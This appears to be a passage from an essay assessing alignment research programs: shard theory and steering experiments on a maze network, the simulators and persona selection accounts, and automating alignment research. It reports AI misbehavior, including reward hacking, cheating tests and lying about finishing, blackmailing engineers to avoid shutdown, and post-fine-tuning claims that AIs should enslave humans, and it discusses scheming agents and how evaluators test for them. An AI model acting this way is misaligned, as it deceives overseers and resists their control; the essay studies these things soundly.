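Shard theory's hard core seems to be that reward strengthens the computations that led to it, and that a trained agent therefore ends up with several shards. The protective belt includes how many shards there are, how they compete and how much the network's design matters.

If shard theory is right, ordinary training should not produce an agent that pursues reward, or any other single goal, in every situation. But Turner agrees that many agents made of shards would eventually settle on something like a single utility function, so finding a highly capable agent with one goal wouldn't refute the theory. There is also no agreed way to find the shards in a network, so it is easy to explain mixed behavior afterward by supposing another shard.

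The claim about reward is more definite, and Turner has since narrowed it. In September 2023 he added a note limiting the essay to methods that adjust an agent's actions directly, without learning a model of the world to plan with. This was a good repair by the standard of Lakatos's classroom, because the limit follows from the essay's argument. A system that plans by estimating future reward does use reward to choose its actions, so Turner's reasoning doesn't cover it.

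Turner's answer to a more recent objection is less convincing. Language models sometimes "reward hack", for example by writing a program that contains the expected test answers instead of solving the problem. Turner replies that such a model has found an unintended solution and is not seeking reward for its own sake. But his 2022 definition of a reward optimizer was about an agent's choices, and he said an agent could meet it without representing reward at all. We could give a model a coding task with faulty tests that a correct program would fail. If it reliably wrote a program that passed them, it would come close to meeting that definition.

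### The maze network

Turner's team studied a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to move a mouse through mazes toward cheese. The network had 3.5 million parameters and trained on 100,000 mazes for 200 million steps. Each time the mouse reached the cheese, the network received a reward and the maze ended. The cheese was always somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right.

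The team then put the cheese elsewhere. The mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the top-right corner, where the cheese used to be. The interesting mazes were the ones with a "decision square", where the path to the cheese splits from the path to the corner.

In *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* (2023), Turner promised to publish the findings whether or not they confirmed his hunches. The team had recorded their own forecasts during the project. They had finished the first phase of experiments before readers saw the questions, and at least one reader had already talked to them about the results. The table compares some of the forecasts with what the team found.

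| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the network combine a cheese-seeking policy with a corner-seeking one? | 60–85% from readers who gave a number | Roughly, but in some mazes the mouse goes to neither |
| Is the mouse likelier to choose cheese that is fewer steps away? | One reader gave 73%; the team thought it obvious | Yes |
| Does straight-line distance to the cheese also matter? | Turner expected it; the same reader gave 70% | Weak evidence |
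| Is cheese more attractive when it is nearer the corner? | The same reader gave 90% | Yes, and this was the strongest effect |
| Is the mouse likelier to choose cheese when the decision square is nearer the corner? | The team expected it; the same reader gave 35% | The first analysis found the opposite, which later looked like a statistical artifact |
| Can someone send the mouse to a range of places in 75% of mazes by editing at most 0.01% of activations? | 1–40% from readers | Editing one activation often worked, but the team did not measure it against this standard |

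The most important test was whether straight-line distance to the cheese affected the mouse's behavior. If the network only optimized for getting reward soon, its behavior should depend on how many steps away the cheese is, regardless of whether the cheese is just behind a wall. Turner reasoned that if seeing cheese nearby had often come before reward, then nearby cheese should attract the mouse even when the path to it is long. He says this was the one behavioral experiment he proposed before the project began.

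The first report, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (Turner, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, March 2023), presented the effect as a success for the theory. But a reader warned that the regression behind it used closely related variables. The two distances from the decision square to the cheese had a correlation of 0.886, which makes their effects hard to separate. Grietzer led a more careful analysis, which left the team with only low confidence in the effect. In a second batch of 10,000 runs, leaving out straight-line distance did not worsen the predictions. Turner later said he would not have made the effect a headline result.

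In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, which followed in October, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) were more confident again. Using three distances, they correctly predicted whether the mouse would reach the cheese 82.4 percent of the time, compared with 71.4 percent for always guessing that it would. They concluded that visual closeness to the cheese activates the network's pursuit of it. Yet without straight-line distance, their accuracy fell only to 81.7 percent.

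They also ran the regression on 13 networks, each trained with the cheese placed in a different-sized region. The number of steps had the expected effect in all 13. The effect of straight-line distance, the prediction most distinctive of shard theory, was the least reliable. It was zero in three networks, close to zero in two more, and reversed in another. Each regression used only about 550 mazes, so some of the variation may be noise.

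It was not clearly novel either. One reader had given it a 70 percent probability, and another had guessed that straight-line distance would matter more than distance through the maze, though that reader had talked to the team. Turner and colleagues promised to review their forecasts in a later post. The main text of the October paper doesn't mention those forecasts, and without the reasoning behind them, outsiders can't tell how much each one relied on shard theory.

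The broader finding of mixed goals is more secure. Turner argued that it refutes the most confident version of the view that training selects whichever goal earns the most reward. Going to the corner was never enough to earn the reward, since the mouse still had to find the cheese. One commenter asked whether anyone held that view. If only reward mattered, a network that memorized its training mazes would do as well as any other, and the commenter had never seen anyone predict that. The result is evidence against an extreme position, but a researcher who sees networks as bundles of learned habits would have expected it too.

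### Moving the mouse

The team's interventions were more impressive than its statistics. A layer about halfway through the network has 32,768 activations, the numbers that layer computes when the network processes an image of the maze. They form 128 grids called channels, and the team found 11 channels in which the high values moved with the cheese.

To check what these channels did, the team replaced the channels' values with values from a different maze. The mouse's most likely move at the decision square changed in 40 percent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, but in only 11 percent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore carried mostly, but not only, information about where the cheese was.

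The team then set a single activation in one channel to a high value, and the mouse often headed for the matching part of the maze. Mini and colleagues scored this by taking the probability of each correct move on the way to a chosen square and averaging over the path:

score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t)

In 13-by-13 mazes the average score was 0.647 with one edited channel and 0.695 with all 11. On a ten-step path, a score of 0.647 means the mouse has only about a 1 percent chance of reaching the end without a wrong move or a pause, so these scores are not success rates. Moving the actual cheese worked better than any edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking it.

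A second method needed no search for channels. The team recorded the layer's activations with the cheese present, a(cheese), and again with it removed, a(no cheese). They then changed the activations a at every later step:

a′ = a − [a(cheese) − a(no cheese)]

Subtracting this "cheese vector" made the mouse mostly ignore the cheese, but adding it had almost no effect. Random changes of a similar size made the mouse behave incoherently. A similar vector for the top-right corner drew the mouse there when added, but did not drive it away when subtracted.

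Grietzer suggested that subtracting the cheese vector stops the network from detecting the cheese. This would explain why adding the vector does nothing, since the network already detects the cheese. It would also explain why a vector from one maze works in another only if the cheese is in nearly the same place. The explanation fits many mazes but not all.

A commenter asked why the team described the edited channel as part of the mouse's motivation and not simply its belief about where the cheese is. If the belief reading is mostly right, the interventions provide little evidence about shards, because a mouse with one fixed goal and a map would also go to the wrong place if someone moved the cheese on its map. Turner answered that any motivation is made of simpler parts, and that one of these parts draws the mouse toward wherever the cheese seems to be. Grietzer added that different channels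 seem to encourage the pursuit of cheese under slightly different conditions. Grietzer's answer is better evidence for the theory, but the team had only begun to work out how the rest of the network used these channels.

### From mice to language models

The cheese vector led the team to conjecture that they could make a language model kinder without retraining it. They would record the model's activations on a prompt that invites a kind reply and on one that invites an unkind reply, then add the difference to its later activations. This technique is now called activation steering. Early in the project, Turner gave a 60 percent chance that it could quickly remove or change a language model's values. He lowered this to 35 percent when other vectors failed on the mouse, then raised it to 65 percent after further results.

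In May 2023 Turner and several colleagues reported that the method worked on GPT-2-XL, an older language model. For example, adding the difference between its activations for "Love" and "Hate" made its writing warmer. A year later Anthropic released Golden Gate Claude, a demonstration model that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge because researchers had strengthened one of its internal features. In the comments on the maze post, Turner then claimed credit for recognizing the importance of such methods well before anyone had steered a language model.

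He deserves much of that credit, but not all of it, because two earlier lines of work didn't depend on shard theory. The maze post cites work in which Subramani and colleagues changed the style of a language model's sentences by adding vectors. Turner took the idea for the cheese vector partly from research on finding a "truth" direction in language models.

Steering has been less successful as a way to control models. In 2025, researchers at Stanford released AxBench, a benchmark that compares ways to make two small open models write about a chosen concept. Prompting worked best and fine-tuning came second, ahead of the existing steering methods. In January 2025, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that their steering vectors had raised a Gemini model's score on a truthfulness test by more than 10 percent. On the next version of Gemini, the vectors no longer beat good prompts,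 and they ended the project. Steering is still useful for studying what a model represents, and other researchers have used much the same subtraction to find "persona vectors" for traits such as flattery.

Turner says he would not have tried the maze project or its interventions without shard theory. In Laudan's terms, steering shows that the theory was worth pursuing, but not that we should accept it. Steering does little to confirm the theory because the method works if a network stores a feature in a consistent direction and later layers use it, which could be true of an agent with many goals, one goal or none.

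### The critics and the diamonds

In December 2022, Lawrence Chan divided shard theory into nine claims. He agreed with much of its spirit but complained that nobody had defined a shard precisely. He suggested looking for shards in small networks, including those trained by Langosco and colleagues. Turner's team reported doing so three months later.

Chan's main objection was that as developers train systems on more kinds of tasks, training should increasingly favor systems that aim at reward itself. A mouse that always finds cheese in one corner can succeed by heading for that corner, but fewer such shortcuts work across many kinds of tasks. Steven Byrnes, who studies how the brain learns, replied that developers don't want this and will change their methods to prevent it. Chan answered that developers would judge those changes by some second measure of success, and so would end up selecting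 for systems that do well on both measures.

The maze results can't settle this, because Chan's argument is about much broader training. It might help to train DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a model of its world, on the same mazes, as one commenter proposed. The commenter offered an even bet that DreamerV3 would find the cheese more than 90 percent of the time, wherever the cheese was. Turner said he would be somewhat surprised by a result above 90 percent and very surprised by one above 99 percent, but he thought the outcome would matter little for language models.

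Chan also doubted that anyone could reliably shape a system's values by choosing its rewards. He pointed to small networks that learned modular addition from identical data but found different solutions, depending only on their random starting values. Turner had described a way to train an AI to value diamonds, which tried to show how such shaping might work. The AI would practice increasingly hard tasks, such as chess and mazes, and receive its reward near a diamond for each success. Once it cared about diamonds and understood its own mind, it would avoid changes to itself that would lead to fewer diamonds.

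Soares thought this would fail because tasks hard enough to produce intelligence would also strengthen goals unrelated to diamonds, such as understanding the world. He also thought the system might come to value glittering things, or being close to diamonds, instead of diamonds themselves. Finally, he argued that when a mind with conflicting values reflects on them, the strongest feeling doesn't always win. Someone who loves mocking a rival group but feels slightly uneasy about it might end up siding with the unease.

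Turner accepted that other shards would form and that the right diamond shard might not. He denied promising a machine that would fill the universe with diamonds, and argued that a system which already chose plans by how many diamonds they produced would reject a plan to stop caring about them. This is a fair reply if diamonds already dominate the system's decisions, but Soares was questioning whether they would. Another commenter thought the shards most closely tied to planning would survive reflection, and that an urge to collect diamonds might not be one of them. The mouse provides no evidence on this question, because it has no memory and doesn't reflect. Other critics have described the same gap more generally, saying that shard theory covers simple habits at the start of training and something like rational agents at the end, but explains little about how one becomes the other.

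### Absorbed, abandoned or drifting?

Turner has said that he stopped developing the theory in public partly because he burned out before getting past the introductory material. He felt that he wasn't getting his intuitions across, and he was tired of people who did not seem to understand the idea telling him that everyone already knew it. Further theory also seemed less important to him until he had confirmed that real networks develop several situational goals, so he decided to concentrate on experiments. Pope later argued, with Nora Belrose, that AI will be fairly easy to control.

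Turner's account differs from drift because he said what he was stopping and why, and his next work produced results that others could check. Researchers with no stake in shard theory have adopted the steering technique. The theory itself looks closer to abandoned, except for its claim about reward, which Turner still defends. The definition of a shard was still called an open question in a September 2024 study of the same maze network.

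If other researchers had absorbed the theory too, they would be using it to predict which goals a new training schedule will produce, and their predictions would get worse without it. A commenter on the maze work asked for such a prediction. If the cheese had appeared in both the top-right and bottom-right corners during training, where would the mouse go when it ignored the cheese? Turner guessed it would go right, but he didn't know whether it would have one shard for going right, a shard for each corner, or something else.

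## Did the simulators account survive changes in how language models are trained?

Unlike shard theory, which is about what rewards do to a network, the simulators account began with networks that had never received a reward. janus published the essay *Simulators* in September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out, while working at the AI safety company Conjecture. It was about models like OpenAI's GPT-3, which had learned only to predict text. Developers now add a great deal of other training, so the account may not fully apply to current models.

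### What janus argued

A language model takes some text and gives a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. To generate text, a program picks a token using these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. janus compared the model to the laws of physics and the growing text to events that obey them. People and rocks obey the same physics, but only people have goals. If a student fails an exam, the failure is the student's, not that of the laws of physics. Similarly, if a character in generated text plans a robbery, the plan belongs to the character (the simulacrum), not to the model (the simulator).

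The simulators account would be mistaken if the model had goals of its own. janus's argument that it has none depends on pre-training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of documents. Training adjusts the model according to how much probability it gave to each correct token. The model writes nothing during this stage, so it can't learn from the consequences of its writing.

The writer Gwern had remarked that people who use GPT for long enough come to see it as an agent that only cares about playing roles. janus replied that such an agent should try to make text easier to predict, improve itself and avoid shutdown, and that nothing in pre-training encourages this. Training can encourage a network to make its task easier when the network controls what it is judged on. For example, a generative adversarial network learns to produce images that a second network can't tell from real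 ones, and one trained on anime characters always hid their hands, which are hard to draw. A text predictor doesn't have this control in pre-training because it doesn't choose its training documents.

Calling a model a "simulator" can't be false, since that is only a choice of words. But janus also made claims that could be:

- A model trained only to predict text doesn't pursue outcomes. It would count against this if such a model steered its writing toward passages that are easy to predict.
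- It can produce characters with any goals, and with any degree of skill up to its own limit. janus called this the "prediction orthogonality thesis". It would be wrong if all the characters shared some aim.
- What a model seems to know depends on the prompt, so no single test reveals its limits. This has held up fairly well. For example, people raised GPT-3's score on one benchmark by up to 30 percent just by reordering the examples in the prompt.
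- Training a model to predict text really does produce something that only predicts text. janus assumed this and left open how anyone could test it.

Critics have also attacked a claim that janus may not have made, that a model works internally by simulating whoever wrote the text. One reviewer pointed to documents that contain a hash, a code that is easy to compute from a message but practically impossible to reverse, followed by the message itself. The writer already had the message, but a model has to predict it from the hash, which is a much harder problem that imitating the writer's thinking won't solve.

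Defenders answered that the essay is about how text develops as the program adds tokens, not about how the model computes each one. The reviewer then asked what the account rules out. One defender proposed working out which real process most likely produced the text so far and expecting the model to write what that process would write next. The reviewer thought this merely described the training task, but it does rule something out. Given the opening of a Magnus Carlsen game, AlphaZero, a system trained to win at chess, would not continue in his style.

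Another reader complained that "it was simulating someone who would say that" doesn't explain why a model said something. Used this way, the account is no better than saying that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". It explains more when we can identify the character from other evidence and then predict what else that character will do.

### What changed after 2022

Developers turn a pre-trained model into a chatbot through post-training. They give it conversations between a user and an assistant, and adjust it to make the assistant's replies more helpful and less harmful. Much of this is reinforcement learning on replies the model wrote. This removes janus's main reason for thinking that the model has no goals, because the model now learns from the consequences of its output. janus had listed the effect of such training as an open question, so a chatbot with goals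 of its own would make the 2022 essay much less relevant to the systems people use, but wouldn't refute it.

*preface to simulacra and simulators* defends the early work on the grounds that developers still build chatbots from pre-trained models. Most of a chatbot's knowledge comes from prediction, and reinforcement learning needs an assistant character to start from. This is a good reason to keep studying prediction, but it doesn't show how far rewards can change the character.

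Later writers have extended the account. Murray Shanahan and colleagues brought it to readers of *Nature* in a 2023 paper on role play. janus said the paper presented the same ideas again and was surprised that the journal accepted it. In "Conditioning Predictive Models", also from 2023, Evan Hubinger and colleagues asked how people could use a purely predictive model safely by choosing the text it continues. One danger they identified is that the model may predict what another, less trustworthy AI would write.

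The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argued in *the void* (2025) that developers had asked models to play an assistant character that barely existed in their training documents, so the models filled in the gaps, partly from what people had written about AI. Hubinger, who works at the AI company Anthropic, agreed with most of the essay but doubted that public discussion of possible alignment problems has much effect.

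The most developed version comes from three of Hubinger's colleagues, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*. They claim no originality for the basic idea, and credit janus among others. In their view, pre-training teaches a model many possible characters, and post-training works like evidence about which of them the assistant is. If c is a character, x a training prompt and y the reply that training reinforces, we can write this as:

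P(c | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, c) × P(c)

Training a language model on a reply makes it more likely to play characters who would have given that reply, and less likely to play others. Marks and colleagues recommend predicting a chatbot's behavior by asking what the assistant character would do. They don't claim that the character explains everything a chatbot does, or that post-training teaches it nothing new.

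### Emergent misalignment

The best-known evidence for this view is a 2025 experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues. They trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which a user asks for ordinary help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole, without mentioning it. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the trained model gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, such as saying that AIs should enslave humans, while the original model never did. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

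On the persona view, the training examples are evidence about the sort of character who would write such code. That character might be malicious, sarcastic or trying to sabotage the user, and would then behave badly elsewhere too. This view also explains why the harm doesn't spread if the user's prompt asks for insecure code, even when the code is the same. Someone who writes it on request may just be following instructions. Developers can make some training data less harmful by adding such requests to the prompts, a method called inoculation prompting.

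A critic in the online discussion of *the persona selection model* argued that its supporters could have explained the opposite result just as easily. If a language model trained on insecure code had stayed harmless, they could have said it had learned to play a well-meaning but careless programmer, since most people who write insecure code are poorly trained, not evil. The critic wanted supporters to make surprising predictions in advance.

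A co-author replied that the code in the experiment looks much worse than ordinary carelessness. He estimated that about a sixth of the examples insert, unprompted, a command that gives every user full access to a file. He also said that emergent misalignment had persuaded him and others who had been skeptical of personas. That is a good answer to the charge of picking evidence to fit a conclusion, but it also confirms that they had not predicted the result.

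Putting numbers into the formula shows how flexible the explanation is. Suppose the model starts with a 1 percent probability that the assistant is malicious, and that a malicious character would write a given piece of insecure code half the time, compared with 5 percent for anyone else. The probability of malice rises to about 9 percent after one example and above 90 percent after three independent ones, and thousands more should make it nearly certain. But if careless characters write such code as often as malicious ones, the examples can't distinguish between them, and most of the probability may go to carelessness. The theory therefore allows anything from a slight effect to a nearly total one, depending on numbers that nobody measured beforehand.

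In a related experiment that is harder to explain away, Betley and colleagues trained a model to use archaic names for birds. It began to answer other questions as if it were the 19th century, saying, for instance, that the United States had 38 states. The critic admitted that if the model had not done this, it would have been a stretch to explain the result by supposing that many people today use old bird names for fun.

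### Persona vectors and stories about AI

If training selects a character, researchers should be able to find traces of that selection inside the network. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues looked for them using persona vectors, which they computed by much the same subtraction as Turner's cheese vector. Adding the vector for a trait such as flattery or malice made the trait stronger. Training on flawed data also shifted the model along these vectors, and the size of the shift correlated at 0.76 to 0.97 with how strongly the model then showed the trait.

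The same vectors were active whether a prompt or training had brought out the trait, as we should expect if training acts like a very strong prompt. Miles Wang and colleagues separately studied emergent misalignment in GPT-4o and found an internal "toxic persona" feature that controlled much of the bad behavior. The feature was also active when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters, so the model seems to have reused something it had learned from human writing.

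Some of the other internal evidence is weaker than it looks. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that researchers could detect emotional content just as well in the activations of pre-trained models as in those of chatbots, and counts this as direct support for the persona selection model. The result shows that post-training didn't create the ability to track emotion, but it doesn't show that the assistant is a character, because any model that predicts human writing well needs that ability.

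The most direct test is to change which characters appear in the pre-training data. In 2026, Tice and colleagues added more descriptions of AIs behaving badly, or of AIs behaving well, and the finished assistant's behavior moved in the same direction. Marks and colleagues had recommended adding stories about admirable AIs, and one of them says their original draft was complete before this result came out. The prediction was also somewhat risky, because at least one reader of "the void" had thought post-training would probably outweigh such effects.

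| Finding | Did the simulators view predict it? |
|---|---|
| Training on insecure code leads to broad misalignment | No. Its supporters accommodated it afterward |
| The harm does not spread if the user asks for the insecure code | It fits well, but supporters gave the explanation afterward |
| Archaic bird names lead to 19th-century answers | It fits well, and the opposite result would have been hard to explain |
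| Persona vectors track the effects of both prompts and training | The 2022 essay is silent on how networks store traits; later versions accommodate it |
| Descriptions of good or bad AIs in pre-training change the finished assistant | Yes, in the later versions, and some informed readers expected otherwise |

### Does reinforcement learning create an agent with its own goals?

The main rival view is that a heavily trained model becomes an agent in its own right and that the friendly assistant is only its mask. People often draw this agent as a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction. Marks and colleagues contrast it with an "operating system" view, in which the model runs the character and has no aims of its own.

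They also describe a possibility in between. Suppose developers train a model to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play a character who lies, or it could switch to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020 whenever the subject comes up. In the second case, no character lies, but the system still deceives the user, and a researcher who looked inside the model for signs of a lying character might find none. One commenter proposed checking this by training a lie detector on the first kind of deception and testing it on the second.

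Reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behavior without any human character to copy. Networks that started from random values have reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by playing against themselves. Marks and colleagues think a chatbot is less likely to develop goals without copying a character, because a model that can already simulate people with goals can adapt one of those characters instead of learning to pursue goals from scratch. They expect this ability to help less if developers train models for work unlike anything a person does, such as running hundreds of factories at once.

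So far, the evidence from trained models is mixed:

- **Reward hacking.** OpenAI researchers found that a model had cheated its grading system during training, and caught it partly because it wrote "let's hack" in its reasoning. Rewards had plainly shaped its behavior, but human writing also contains plenty of characters who cheat on tests.
- **Pleasing the grader.** Anthropic researchers produced a model that did things it expected training to reward, even when training did not reward them. Both sides can use this result, because the researchers had first trained the model on documents describing what its grader liked. It may have learned to want reward, or to play an AI of the kind the documents described.
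- **Blackmail.** Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, recall that models from across the industry sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid shutdown. A model with a drive to survive might do this, and so might a model playing the kind of AI that appears in thrillers.
- **Recognizing its own writing.** *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports that a chatbot can tell its own text from that of people and other models after a sentence or two, while pre-trained models can't. This counts against the idea that post-training only selects among existing characters. The paper suggests that what the chatbot recognizes is the assistant character, which would still fit a modified persona view.

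Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was flipping a coin to choose between a probability puzzle (heads) and a program for poisoning a city's water (tails). The model had to continue the user's message, not reply as the assistant. It wrote "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. Across 50 versions of the test, with different tasks and with heads and tails swapped, it generally favored the outcome that led to the task it preferred. The pre-trained version gave heads and tails about the same probability.

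A pure predictor should treat the coin as fair, so post-training had done more than choose a character for the assistant's own lines. But each view can explain this result. The model itself may have acquired the assistant's preferences, the assistant's traits may have spread to everything the model writes, or the model may have learned to tell stories in which events turn out as the assistant would prefer. Marks and colleagues concede that observations like this do little to decide between the views.

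They also say that they did not find the persona view less useful in 2025, although post-training grew substantially that year. This is only an impression, and nostalgebraist has nearly the opposite one. In *llm assistant personas seem increasingly incoherent (some subjective observations)*, he writes that assistants' personas now seem less coherent to him even as the models become more capable. His impression counts for something because he helped develop the account, but neither side has measured the trend.

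Another commenter, drawing on the forecast "AI 2027", expects reinforcement learning to distort the assistant gradually until it resembles no character in the pre-training documents. One of the authors compared this to the forelimbs of mammals, which differ greatly although they come from the same ancestral limb, and the commenter agreed. If that happens, the assistant may still have begun as a character, but knowing this will no longer help us predict what it does. The account's defenders should therefore say how far a trained model can depart from any known character before they would stop calling it one, because otherwise no behavior could count as evidence against the account.

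### What does wide uptake show?

Few conceptual ideas in alignment have spread as far as the simulators account. Scott Alexander summarized janus's essay for a large audience on Astral Codex Ten, and Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* explains chatbots to general readers in terms of roles and characters. Researchers with no obvious connection to janus now treat the idea as background. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) cites the persona selection model before presenting a way to make unwanted personas harder to bring out.

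Uptake like this shows that people find the vocabulary convenient, which has some value. One admirer of "Simulators" found the essay obvious at first, but later realized that it gave him a single name for a mistake he had been arguing against case by case. He also noticed that people praised the idea and then kept talking as if the model were one person with one set of beliefs. Some readers drew conclusions that janus had rejected, such as that a model trained on human writing could never do better than the people who wrote it. janus has said that the essay mostly makes obvious points, and that they would feel they had failed if it proved to be their most significant contribution.

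Putting the vocabulary into mathematics doesn't necessarily make it say more. *R²A* (2026) builds on the persona selection model by splitting a model's behavior into two stages:

π(τ | x, p) = ∫ q(z | x, p) P(τ | x, z) dz

Here x is the task, p is a description of the desired persona, z is the persona the model adopts, and τ is what it then does. Separating the choice of persona from its performance may be useful to engineers, who can try to improve each stage on its own. But it isn't evidence that models contain personas, because we could describe any system this way, even a thermostat, by letting z stand for whatever the system is about to do. *R²A* notes that the two stages need not exist as separate parts of the model.

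The methods that the simulators account suggests are better evidence of its survival than its vocabulary. Stated without the words "persona" and "simulator", the account claims that training on one behavior also strengthens other behaviors that tend to go with it in human writing. This claim can be tested, and it suggests that developers could reword a training prompt or add better stories about AI. Both methods have worked in experiments. That makes the account more than Ngo's "evocative metaphor", but less than he asked of expected utility theory, because most of the explanations came after the results.

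Researchers could now test the account with riskier predictions. Before fine-tuning a model on some narrow behavior, they could use the pre-trained version to estimate which other traits go with that behavior and how strongly, then publish a forecast of how far each trait will spread. They could repeat this on models with much more reinforcement learning. If the forecasts got steadily worse as that training increased, the results would show where the account stops working.

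## Does AI-written research make progress easier or harder to recognize?

Someone who publishes a forecast about a language model can test the forecast by training the model. AI systems can already run many experiments of this kind, and a leading proposal for aligning very capable AI is to give such systems a growing share of the research. They could also produce far more conceptual work than the four programs have, but this would help only if someone could tell which of it was good.

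In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people check it. Sometimes researchers can measure improvement with a single number, such as a score for how well a model predicts text. In most of science, they rely on experiments and formal proofs, which have settled many disputes. In conceptual research, as he defines it, they can use neither, so they think and argue without ever getting to see the answer. His examples include philosophy, attempts to clarify what agency is, and plans for alignment that nobody can test yet.

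By this definition, even very abstract work isn't conceptual if it makes testable predictions, as Einstein's theory of relativity did. The four programs contain both conceptual and non-conceptual work. For example, anyone with the training can verify the main theorem about logical induction, but whether its criterion captures good reasoning is a conceptual question.

Carlsmith thinks people have a weak record of judging conceptual research, because their disagreements about it last so long. He therefore proposes automating experimental work first and using it to find better ways of judging conceptual work. For example, automated researchers could test whether listening to two AI systems debate helps a judge reach the right answer. They could also study how models behave on questions whose answers we can check, which might give us grounds for trusting them on questions whose answers we can't.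 He is cautiously optimistic that this first stage won't require major conceptual advances, though he expects the whole path to safe superintelligence to need some.

### Errors that nobody catches

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, argue that such a plan could fail even if no AI system tries to sabotage it. They imagine a series of AI agents, each of which helps people decide whether the next one is safe to deploy. At every step, the researchers have to estimate:

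P(Agent N+1 is not scheming | evidence)

Scheming here means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Researchers can't safely deploy a dangerous agent to see what it does, so they use substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and then have to judge how much they can learn from these substitutes. Bowkis and colleagues call this a "hard-to-supervise fuzzy task", meaning that it has no clear criteria for success and human judgment about it is systematically flawed. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. For example, most people can reliably tell whether a picture shows a bus, even though they couldn't define the criteria they use.

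Combining evidence is also hard to supervise. Suppose ten papers each suggest that the next agent is safe, but all of them assume that the persona selection model is correct. If we start at even odds and each paper doubles the odds of safety, ten independent papers would give odds of 1,024 to 1, or a risk of about 0.1 percent. Now suppose there is still a 10 percent chance that the shared assumption is wrong, in which case the papers tell us nothing. The risk is then:

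0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50% ≈ 5%

This is about fifty times higher, although none of the papers need contain a mistake.

Scientists have often misjudged evidence and recovered. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through an invisible ether, until experiments and Einstein's theory changed their minds. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment researchers can't count on such corrections, because an overconfident assessment could lead someone to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

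They also expect AI-written errors to be harder to spot than human ones. If developers train a system on human approval, it will learn to avoid the mistakes that reviewers notice, and the others will remain. It may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test" and so revealing the purpose of the test to the model taking it. Copies of one model will tend to share blind spots, and they may produce more work than anyone has time to read.

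The argument about missing corrections is strongest when applied to the decision to deploy. A bad definition of agency does no harm until someone relies on it, so critics of conceptual research usually have time to find the problem. They may have much less time if AI systems produce several years' worth of theory in a month.

So far, the claim that AI errors are harder to catch is supported mostly by reasoning. Bowkis and colleagues report that on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 lied about finishing in 29 percent of samples. Evaluators caught these cases, so the figures show that errors are common but not that they are hard to catch. Bowkis and colleagues propose a better test, in which one team has an AI agent hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team tries to find them with AI help.

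### How well do people and models judge arguments?

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, measured how much experts agree about conceptual work. They collected texts that defend a position in subjects such as AI safety, decision theory and ethics, along with critiques of each text. Experts rated each critique from 0 to 1. The idea is that people who disagree about whether utilitarianism is true may still agree on whether a particular objection to it is good.

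One text contains an argument meant to derive an "ought" from an "is": Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts gave this critique 0, 0 and 0.05, since the premise only reports what someone believes. Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. The experts gave nearly full marks to another critique, that the "ought" is hidden in the second premise.

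Four to six people independently rated a sample of about 50 critiques, then discussed them for seven to eight hours. On a measure that combines the different ratings, each person's scores differed from the group's final average by 0.08 to 0.13 before the discussion and by 0.06 to 0.07 after it. GPT-5, the best model at the time, differed by 0.17. Most of the large disagreements had come from different readings of the texts, and only three remained after the discussion. People who disagreed about a critique's conclusion could still agree on its strength.

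This agreement is somewhat better than Carlsmith's view of conceptual research would suggest, but the raters may have persuaded one another, and the final average included their own scores. The task was also much easier than judging a research program. Rating a short text took 5 to 15 minutes, while Dewey spent about 100 hours on MIRI's agenda and was still unsure what to make of it.

Models have since improved, but unevenly. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, August 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 correctly answered 98 percent of its decision-theory questions, which have right answers. At rating arguments, the best models were still well below the level the researchers think possible, although the researchers loosely expect models to start approaching it within about a year.

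*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes a model that agreed more closely with the experts after training on their ratings. Most of the gain came from recognizing poor critiques, many of them written by models. A judge like this could help researchers throw out bad work, but it may not help them much in choosing between two plausible theories.

### One conjecture, two proofs

Wentworth expects to hand some research to AI if time is short. But he argues in *The Plan* that human understanding will mostly remain the bottleneck, because people must be able to "distinguish slop from actual progress". Slop is output that looks plausible but has little value. A problem from his own program has since tested this view.

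The problem concerns two versions of a natural latent. In the strict version, we can nearly work out the latent from either X₁ or X₂ alone. In the looser version, X₁ need not determine the latent, as long as we learn almost nothing more about it from X₂ once we know X₁. Suppose your bathroom mirror fogs up and your goose pimples disappear at about the same temperature. Once you have seen the mirror, you learn almost nothing more about the temperature from your skin, but you still don't know exactly what it is. The temperature is therefore a latent only in the looser sense. Whether the temperature is above or below the point where both things change is a strict latent, because you can nearly always work that out from either the mirror or your skin.

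Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that a good looser latent Λ always comes with a strict latent Γ that is nearly as good. With a single constant C for all systems, the conjecture is:

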